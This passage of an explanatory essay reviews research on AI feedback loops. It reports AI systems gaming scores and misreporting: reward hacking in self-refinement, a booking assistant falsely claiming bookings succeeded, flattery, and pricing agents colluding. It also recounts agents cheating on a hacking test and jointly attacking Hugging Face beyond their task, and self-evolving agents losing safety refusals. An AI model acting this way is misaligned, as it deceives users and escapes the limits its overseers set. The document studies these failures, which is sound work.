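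However, the average squared error is lowest when the site predicts about 83 per cent. That prediction is too high, because only about 77 per cent of the readers then click, but it also makes the readers more alike, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. The error falls from 0.1875 at 75 per cent, where ordinary retraining stops, to 0.1833. A site that picks its model by the final error therefore has a reason to push its readers further.

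The gap is small here, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that it stays small if people react weakly and the loss is well behaved. But it can also be very large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a follow-up paper, gives an example in which retraining can settle on the model with the highest error of any model, when error is measured after the population has reacted to the model.

A loop in which the system only adapts to its users can still do harm, as the bank example shows, but it doesn't reward the system for finding new ways to change them. When training does reward the system for changing its users, the loop is a stronger optimisation process, because training will keep whichever method works best.

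### Hidden incentives

A developer may not know which kind of loop they have built. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how a small change to the training method can turn one kind into the other. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change that a system causes in its own input data. A news recommender can cause it by driving some readers away or by changing what the remaining readers like.

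In their terms, a system has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the system learns as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if enough training would lead the system to act on it. Ordinary training often hides the incentive, because each update uses only the error on the current data, while a shift improves the score later.

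Krueger and colleagues built two small problems that show whether a learner acts on an incentive to influence later rounds. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. A learner that minimises only its present error should never accept a larger error now to make the next round easier.

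The other problem is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Compared with cooperating, defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward but takes a full point off the next round's. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −½. Training counted only the current reward, so the agent should have learned to defect.

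Plain learning methods behaved as intended on both problems. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Learners in large populations often began to sacrifice present reward for future reward, especially when the copying was frequent. A learner that cooperated in the last round scores better in this one, so it is more likely to be copied, even though none of its own updates trained it to look ahead.

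Cooperation can arise without an outer process of this sort. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, led the agent to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. An agent that tends to repeat its moves usually cooperates just after it has cooperated, so Q-learning credits the current move with rewards that the previous one earned.

In a simulated news service, population-based training made recommendations accurate sooner and also shifted readers' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Because the researchers had built the simulation so that recommendations would change readers, the finding is only that population-based training made the change larger. This happened only for recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate.

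They also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's sacrifice benefits whichever one comes next. This remedy largely worked on the two small problems but not in the news service.

These experiments are old and used very small learners, so we can't infer from them how often commercial systems steer their users. But they show, on a small scale, how choosing versions by their overall scores could produce something like the hypothetical assistant that nudged people towards easier questions.

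### Loops without retraining

A loop can also run while the model stays the same, because the text of a conversation carries the result of one round into the next. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One copy of a model edited an essay, and another copy commented on it and scored it from 1 to 10. They repeated this five times.

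The researchers began with 23 personal essays written for college applications. They varied how many earlier rounds the editor and the judge could see, which gave 92 sequences of drafts for each model. Three human readers with humanities backgrounds scored each draft using the same written criteria as the judge, without seeing the other drafts in the sequence.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is calculated, and "in-context" means that this happened within the conversation. A third copy of the model scored each draft without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Generosity toward machine-written essays therefore doesn't explain the judge's high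 scores on its own.

The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was statistically significant only when the editor and the judge were given the same amount of history. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model reading the same conversation come to misread the criteria in the same way. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both the judge's scores and the human scores rose steadily. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the human scores for its output rose towards the end.

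Pan and colleagues also describe another team's experiment, in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to draw more engagement and the tweets became more toxic. That experiment used simulated humans, and the judge in the essay experiment was also a stand-in for a reader. If a real person were the judge, a long exchange might also change that person's standards, but the essay experiment did not test this.

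The problem persists in models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *COBALT* (2026) gave newer models faulty test cases for programs they were writing. Even the latest models tested often responded by reward hacking when they should have defended a correct program. Training on deliberately faulty feedback reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The effect lasts longer if someone saves the result. A company can improve a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message, by testing changes and keeping those that raise a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a defect-finding system in which one such change raised the share of explanations that passed an automated check from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt had picked up vocabulary that the checker scored highly, but the system was no more precise at finding defects.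 This is a single case in a mainly theoretical paper. A misleading instruction in a shared prompt affects every later user, rather than just one conversation, until somebody removes it.

### Training for approval

Firms have commercial reasons to train on users' reactions, which cost them nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the process repeated with the updated model.

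The conversations covered personal problems, failed bookings, risky decisions and politics. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. The booking assistant learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through, because users could not see the error message. In other cases, it learned to ask users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The model also learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

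The conversations about risky decisions come closest to a loop in which the system is rewarded for changing people. Simulated users who went ahead with something harmful, such as trying a drug for the first time, had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. The chats about politics and personal problems lasted one exchange, so in those the model could only learn to tell users what they already wanted to hear.

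In another version of the chats about personal problems, only 2 per cent of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from hints about their character, and encouraged their drug use or violence while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the hints did not mention gullibility. In a service with a million users, 2 per cent would be 20,000 people, and average scores could hide the harm to them. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

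Adding safety examples did little to change the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant then talked users out of booking more often.

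The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the rules for how they gave ratings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can find and exploit a weakness in feedback, but weak evidence about how common such weaknesses are.

El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience in *Moloch's Bargain*. Models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. A simulated audience with 20 personas compared pairs of messages and explained its choices. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the winning messages, then used GPT-4o to check new messages for harmful content.

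The table gives results for a training method that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that the audience liked the trained model's messages no better than those of the original model.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Harmful content | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
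| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose, from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama. The harm often consisted of small made-up details. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material, and another changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

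The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look starker. Its figure of 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training methods, and the "gain in sales" is a win rate 6.3 percentage points above 50 per cent.

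It is also unclear how much the false claims contributed to the approval. Qwen made more false product claims although its pitches became hardly more popular, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Training on polished marketing copy may make a model invent more details whether or not the audience rewards them. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). This confirms the gain in approval but doesn't show that false claims caused it.

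### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in the widely used ChatGPT, noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training as another reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believes the user ratings probably increased the flattery further, because they can favour agreeable answers. The model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the effect worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

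OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

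The trial also resembles the outer process in Krueger's experiments. Training adjusted the model's answers using several signals, and then OpenAI decided whether to keep the result partly by watching how users responded to it. Flattery could gain at both stages. But the account doesn't show that the update changed users in a way that later training rewarded, and the update was in use for only a few days. It is clearer evidence of training for approval than of a complete loop. (The personas that emerged in some GPT-4o conversations, and that users then spread, involve a different process.)

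OpenAI's explanation is also only an early assessment by the company responsible. Ratings are unlikely to be the only source of sycophancy in language models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through three families of models whose developers had published their training data and the versions saved after each stage. It found that sycophancy came mainly from pre-training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text, and from training on example answers, rather than from later training on people's preferences. This weakens the claim that users teach models to flatter them, but it does not rule out OpenAI's explanation, since a further reward for pleasing users could still strengthen an existing tendency.

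### What firms wanted and what they got

Much of this is ordinary engagement-seeking by firms. Newspapers and broadcasters competed for attention long before anyone trained a model on ratings. Firms want high ratings, frequent use and sales, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* points out that developers tend to gain from the engagement that sycophantic models attract, while users bear the risks.

A firm can want good ratings without wanting everything that produces them. A travel company, for example, does not want its assistant to invent bookings, because it will soon face customers with no ticket. OpenAI withdrew an update that its own trial suggested people liked, and its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. This is reasonable evidence that it was not pursuing flattery, though it was pursuing the numbers that flattery raised. By contrast, a seller who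 discovers that false claims about silicone win customers, and keeps using those claims, has adopted the target as its own. If honest competitors then feel they must do the same, the case becomes a coordination failure.

Some of these loops would stop if humans did the work, but others would not. Loan officers who set interest rates by judgement can also cause the defaults they fear. Their decisions would vary more than an AI system's and they would learn more slowly, but the loop would continue. When predictions merely follow their own effects, the process is therefore mostly an old one that AI makes faster and more uniform.

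Training that rewards a system for changing its users is more plausibly new. Human staff can also flatter customers or prey on gullible ones, but if a call centre's staff invented bookings, some employees could object or report it. Through training, a system can learn to identify the 2 per cent of users who reward harmful advice and treat them differently, without anyone at the firm knowing that the group exists. This unnoticed targeting would probably stop without the AI.

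Slow changes in users would be the most worrying result, but the evidence for them is the weakest. When Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, the model did not become noticeably more harmful than with one or two steps, apparently because the training was too unstable. Better training methods might remove that limit. Slow changes would also be harder to correct than a bad update, because a firm can restore an earlier version of its model in a day, but doing so would not undo the changes in its users.

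## Groups of AI agents that pursue an end none was given

AI agents now bargain with other agents, pass work to them and read what they have written. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes "emergent agency", in which harmless systems combine into a group whose goals or capabilities differ in kind from those of its members.

Saying that a group has an emergent goal is a stronger claim than saying it has a new capability. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone, but that doesn't show that the pair has a goal of its own. To have an emergent goal, the group would have to steer towards an outcome that none of its members was steering towards, and return to that course after a disturbance.

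### How a group gets a direction

Sometimes the agents' effects add up. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this accidental steering. Suppose a system becomes unsafe when agents push it by more than 10 units in total, and five agents each push it by 3. Each agent would pass a safety test on its own, and so would any three together, but four would push the system by 12. This can do harm, but it isn't yet an optimisation process, because if an operator removes two of the five agents, the total drops to 9 and stays there.

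A group can recover from a disturbance only if its members respond to one another, which they can do through a shared signal alone. On an overfished lake, the signal is the size of the catch. If two boats leave, the stock grows and each trip brings in more fish, so the remaining boats go out more often until the stock is low again, even though no crew is trying to deplete it.

Agents in a group can also copy one another. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of language-model agents in 15 settings. In one, ten agents debated how to repair a faulty phone, and a moderator chose between two plans. When the moderator initially opposed the majority's plan, it switched to that plan in 75 per cent of runs if the majority was right and in every run if the majority was wrong. The group's direction depended heavily on how many agents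 supported each plan, which the researchers had set.

Dividing work among AI agents can remove a safeguard that each agent has when working alone. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as a trip to a city that shares its name with others. Working alone, GPT-4o asked what the user meant. As the planner in a team with booking agents, it picked a city without asking, and no booking agent questioned the choice. The same thing happened in a team that handled share trades. Each agent had a task to finish, and none of those tasks included asking questions.

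The last way is mutual adaptation, in which each agent learns what works against the others while they are learning too. Researchers have studied this most closely in pricing.

### How pricing programs learn not to compete

Suppose two shops sell similar goods, and each uses a program that sets prices to maximise that shop's own profit. Economists compare the result with two benchmarks. At the competitive prices, neither shop could gain by changing its own price alone. The monopoly prices are those that a single owner of both shops would choose. A profit-gain index shows where the observed profit lies between the two:

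index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If the shops would together earn 20 under competition and 30 under monopoly, but they earn 28, the index is (28 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.8. They have gained four fifths of what they could by not competing.

High prices are hard to sustain because each shop has an incentive to undercut the other. At a joint profit of 28, each shop earns 14 per round. A shop that cuts its price might earn 19 for one round, after which its rival cuts too and both earn 10 per round until prices recover. If this price war lasts one round, the undercutter earns 29 over two rounds instead of 28, so undercutting pays. If it lasts two rounds, the undercutter earns 39 over three rounds instead of 42, so undercutting no longer pays.

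Pricing programs can learn to avoid undercutting each other without being instructed to cooperate. For each recent combination of prices, a program that uses Q-learning estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge next. It starts by trying prices more or less at random and adjusts its estimates as the profits come in. If the rival usually answers a price cut with another cut, the estimated value of undercutting falls. The rival may also learn that matching a cut is better than keeping a high price and losing customers.

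In 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, showed that simulated sellers could learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The pair therefore passed the test of recovering from a disturbance. Their behaviour protected both sellers' profits, although neither program had been instructed to protect its rival's.

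Huang and colleagues define tacit collusion by two conditions: the sellers earn more than they would under competition, and they respond to one another in ways that make deviating unprofitable. The second condition is needed because a high index alone does not establish collusion. Two badly trained programs that never discovered undercutting would also earn high profits, but a single aggressive competitor would ruin them.

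### Language models as sellers

A language model has learned from text that discusses price wars, so it doesn't have to discover them by trial and error. The prices it sets can depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, compared two openings for the instructions of a pair of competing sellers, one stressing long-run profit and the other mentioning undercutting and the quantities sold. The two openings led to markedly different prices, and the difference remained when the researchers added noise, made demand uneven or gave the two firms different pricing agents.

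The wording of the opening seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to, rather than what they knew. Only the second opening included the fact that lower prices sell more goods, but agents with the first opening already knew this when the researchers asked them.

With the opening that stressed long-run profit, prices sometimes rose above even the monopoly level. Prices that high reduce both sellers' profits, so a well-run cartel would not choose them. They may reflect a general reluctance to cut prices more than any skill at collusion.

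Huang and colleagues tested three sellers whose goods cost 10 to make. In each of ten rounds, the cheapest seller won the sale, and all three could send one another short messages that committed them to nothing. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed high throughout. This happened in 4 of 15 runs:

| Instructions to the sellers | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
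| Maximise total profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, plus advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice, plus a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

Huang and colleagues suspect that personas and greater capability make collusion more likely, but there were too few runs to tell. If the persona made no difference, and three of the ten runs with long-term advice were going to be collusive anyway, all three would still fall into the same group of five one time in six. The messages also make "tacit" a doubtful label. The count uses only prices, so it does not test whether the sellers would have punished one that undercut them, which is half of the definition.

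In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), two sellers both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and shared a system prompt. They competed in four simulated markets for 30 rounds each, and could see each other's prices but not each other's costs, sales or profits. Tian added a further step, in which another language model read the records afterwards and rewrote the part of the prompt that gave strategic advice. That part started out empty and was rewritten three times.

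Much of the advice it wrote looks like ordinary business sense. It told sellers to stay a steady amount below the competitor's price, raise prices when the competitor's drifted up, avoid ties, and stop experimenting after a couple of weak results. But if both sellers follow such advice, their prices can rise together, and neither has much reason to start a price war.

The sellers already charged more than the competitive price before any rewriting, and the rewriting did not significantly change their total profit. It made prices steadier and brought each seller's profit closer to its monopoly level. Chance alone would produce a change that large about 3 per cent of the time. The pattern also held in four new markets.

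This is weaker evidence of an emergent goal than the paper's title suggests. The model that rewrote the prompt was tasked with raising the sellers' combined profit, so the joint target was partly given, although Tian's rules forbade the model to use the prompt to pass secrets between the sellers. The experiment is a better model of a situation that could easily arise, in which competing shops rent the same pricing assistant and its supplier improves the shared prompt using all the shops' results. The supplier's updates then coordinate the shops' prices even though the shops have not agreed to anything.

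### Where the direction came from in other experiments

In several of the other experiments by Huang and colleagues, the harmful direction can be traced to a single member. In one, a team of five agents chose a medical treatment. The researchers had set up one agent as a senior doctor with biased judgement who recommended the wrong plan. When nothing drew attention to the doctor's experience, the team never followed this advice in ten runs. When the instructions to the last two agents stressed that experience, the team followed the advice in all ten runs, even though those two agents had also read that authorities can be wrong.

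In another experiment, one agent could see a whole map and had to describe it to a partner that could not. Both had instructions to put the team's score first and their own second. The agent that saw the map gave false values in 72 of 128 reports, often making good squares look slightly worse and mediocre ones slightly better. The deception came from one agent, which had a motive because it could then take the good squares itself.

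In a third case, three agents queued for computing time. Each needed 10 hours, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that had just finished a stage of its job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent moved the third ahead of the second. The third often moved the first to the front in return, and when these moves were free, the two tended to use up all the cheap hours. The first agent had written in its log that it was "creating an ally", so at least one of them intended the alliance.

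The clearest example of a group moving toward an outcome that no agent was pursuing came from five agents that shared 20 units of computing power. Each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests totalled more than 20, the server multiplied each of them by (20 / total)². Each agent would therefore get 4 units if all five asked for 4, but only 8 × (20/40)² = 2 units if all five asked for 8. The agents asked for too much under every set of instructions, though they did better when told to put avoiding an overload first. No agent was trying to overload the server, but each had a reason to let the others be the ones to ask for less, as in other coordination failures.

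Huang and colleagues also tested whether two agents could invent a code to pass a secret number past a third agent that blocked anything numerical. They failed in all ten runs. But both agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Soon afterwards, a much larger group of newer agents quickly set up a channel that nobody had given them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of them found one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated and published their findings in *Brief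 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this board.

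Within hours, agents had worked out how to obtain the hidden codes without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and took it to mean that an automated judge would examine their records and disqualify cheats, so they looked for ways to make cheating appear legitimate. As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI was not using such a judge, and the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the codes. Much of what the group did over the following days was based on this shared mistake.

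The work soon became organised. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it its notes, and the new agent started assigning work to others. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The agents developed conventions for claiming tasks, vetoing changes to shared tools and telling others to stop, but these sometimes failed and conflicts followed.

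Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer. The investigators judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. This is good evidence of an emergent capability.

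The attack grew out of the same effort. Agents thought that records held by Hugging Face might reveal how the judge worked. On 11 July, after one of them had found a way in, hundreds of others stopped their own work and joined. About 700 agents took part in total, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. The investigators concluded that the main motive was to understand the scoring rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, reports that this was also the most common reason in the agents' own written reasoning. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the board's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

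Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

The evidence has gaps. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts and could remove confidential details, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's separate report. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents involved. They warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

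### A shared aim or an aim of the group

Much of this behaviour can be explained without a group goal. The agents with impossible tasks all had the same problem, and a general way of cheating would have solved it for all of them. Similarly, people locked in a building will look for a way out together even if the crowd has no aim of its own.

The agents that risked their own tasks are harder to explain this way, because an agent that cared only about its own score would leave the sacrifice to others. But the sacrifice was often smaller than it looks. Recruiters sought out agents with little budget left, and one recruiter argued that a volunteer's score was already worthless because the volunteer had seen a code obtained by cheating. One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations. An agent trained to help other agents might make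 real sacrifices even if the group had no goal of its own.

Disturbances provide a better test, and the incident included several. The group's work continued after its founder handed it over to another agent. When that agent became less active, other coordinators took over. But the mass shutdown on 12 July removed all eleven agents that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack, and the effort dwindled. The decline is difficult to interpret because so many ordinary members disappeared at the same time and the attack had not revealed anything useful about the scoring.

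An earlier disturbance is more informative. Agents had already been leaving messages for one another in June. On 6 July, during a security investigation, OpenAI replaced the system they had used, which erased every message. It restarted the tests the next day, and agents were communicating again less than a day later. The behaviour returned even though no record of the old group had survived on the board. The most likely cause is that the old and new agents were similar models in a similar situation with similar impossible tasks.

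That suggests a disposition shared by many copies more than a goal that belonged to the group. But the disposition didn't specifically include attacking Hugging Face. Nobody had assigned the attack, and it became a common project only through what agents told one another. The group therefore seems to have produced its own intermediate goal in service of an aim its members already shared. A sharper test would be to give some members solvable tasks after they had joined and see whether they kept working for the board. Researchers can also use statistical tests to look for coordination that the members' separate aims don't explain.

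### Cartels and crowds are old

A sceptic could say that none of this is new, since firms fixed prices and crowds ran out of control long before computers existed. Hammond and colleagues accept that the factors behind multi-agent risk, including emergent agency, are not specific to AI, and Huang and colleagues describe their results as failures already familiar from human societies.

For pricing, the sceptic is mostly right. Sellers have always wanted high prices, and the managers of two neighbouring petrol stations can learn to match each other's prices without speaking. If people took over from the programs, the process would slow down but not stop. With programs, though, a firm can end up in something like a cartel without any of its staff knowing. Competition law generally depends on finding an agreement, and in these cases there may not be one.

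The Hugging Face attack is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI wanted isolated agents that stayed within their tasks and no market rewarded what they did. Human candidates who face an impossible exam might well share ways to cheat, but it is much harder to imagine nine tenths of several hundred joining an attack on an outside company within hours, just to learn how the exam is marked. People differ, so some would refuse and others would report it. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a single model, so an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade most of the others. Groups of agents that share a model may become common, since developers can copy a trained model as often as they like.

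The same uniformity lets the developer control the agents in a way that nobody can control a human crowd. OpenAI says it deactivated the main model after the incident, which stopped every copy at once. Rival firms' pricing agents have no common owner who could do the same, and the first firm to switch off its agent would lose money.

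## Agents that rewrite themselves or train their successors

When OpenAI replaced its agents' message system in July 2026, it erased everything they had written to one another. Developers build other agents to keep what they write and use it later. Such an agent might save notes on what succeeded, rewrite its own instructions, or produce training examples for the next model, so its output helps determine how it or its successor behaves.

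### How one version shapes the next

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write one round of this loop as

Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ)

Here Πⱼ is the whole agent when it starts task *j*, including its language model, instructions, memory, tools (programs it can run) and the order in which its parts work. τⱼ is the record of what it did, rⱼ is the feedback it got, and *f* is the rule that produces the next version of the agent from these three. For example, a customer-service agent might settle a complaint, get five stars, write a note about what went well, and read the note before the next complaint.

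*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for counting an agent as self-evolving. The first is directed optimisation, which means that a score or other feedback steers the changes towards better performance. The second is cross-session persistence, which means that the changes outlast the session in which the agent made them. The third is autonomous control, which means that the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step. An agent that simply stores every conversation lacks directed optimisation, and a model that people tune with their own ratings lacks autonomous control. Most of the experiments below meet the conditions only in part, because the researchers decided when the agent would update.

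Small errors can add up in such a loop when each agent judges its successor by its own standards, as they do when a carpenter cuts fifty boards and uses each one as the template for the next. If every cut comes out a millimetre too long, the last board is 50 millimetres too long, although it differs from its own template by only one. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the last board is typically about 7 millimetres off. If the carpenter uses the original board as the template every time, the error never exceeds a millimetre.

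Drift of this kind becomes an optimisation process only when the feedback keeps favouring the same direction, such as cheaper answers or fewer refusals. The system then has an outcome to return to, so if someone restores an old version, the same feedback should move it in that direction again.

### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They looked for it in an agent's memory, model, workflow and tools.

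The largest change came from memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, spent three rounds fixing software and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Before this, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Because the comparison is only between prompts with and without memory, it can't separate the effect of what the agent had learned from the effect of adding a lot of text about getting code to work. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and to decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9 per cent.

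Another experiment followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour on ten test queries stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, according to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. The company wanted to satisfy customers without giving its money away, so the new target came from how the agent interpreted its own history. In a related test with 40 hand-written cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro chose what had earned good feedback in the past over what served the user or the business more than 60 per cent of the time. They never did so without memories of that feedback. Because the researchers wrote those memories, the test shows how models use a misleading history, but not how often agents would acquire one.

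Self-training eroded safety more gradually. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested scored worse on safety after this training, even though the self-made data contained nothing openly harmful. A further round of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, which was still below its level before self-training.

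The workflow result has the clearest mechanism. An automatic search spent 20 rounds rearranging how a coding agent worked, and settled on having it produce three answers and pick the best. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The selection step favoured detailed answers, so it could choose a full working attack over a harmless imitation. The search had optimised only for scores on ordinary programming problems, where favouring detail helped.

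The results for tools are weaker evidence of an optimisation process. Across eight models, agents that wrote a tool for one job and reused it on a riskier one behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. That rate is high, but each case had only two steps, and one carelessly written tool would produce the same result.

### Wrong lessons from easy problems

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, propose that an agent's experience after release can undo what its developers trained into it, sometimes abruptly. In one experiment, agents attempted mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, with a deduction of 0.2 points, or by writing code, with a deduction of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. If an agent can solve an easy problem either way, writing code lowers its score by half a point. On a hard problem,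 writing code raises the expected score whenever it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

The researchers had trained one small model to use code when it helped, rewarding it for both correct answers and the use of code. At first it used code on 57.3 per cent of the hard problems and got 59.2 per cent of them right. After five rounds of experience with easy problems, it used code on 17.2 per cent of the hard ones and got 45.2 per cent right. The same model without this training fell less, from 54.8 to 50.3 per cent correct, and so ended up more accurate.

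The agent had drawn a reasonable conclusion from an unrepresentative sample. Only the history in its prompt had changed, not its model, so deleting that history would have undone the effect. The word "tipping" therefore suggests a more permanent change than the one that occurred, though an agent that carries its history from job to job has no reason to delete it.

Han and colleagues also ran a game in which eight agents chose whether to collude, after training that discouraged it. When collusion needed only four agents to succeed, it started lower in the trained agents (35.7 per cent with the more effective training method, against 76.8 per cent without training) but rose as they saw it succeed. When it needed six or eight, collusion usually declined, often to almost zero. However, the instructions called colluding "investing" in a shared pool, which is not obviously wrong, and it was profitable.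 Experience does not always weaken the effect of training. In a separate bargaining experiment, trained agents kept to their assigned side fairly consistently for all six rounds.

### Learning to win bids

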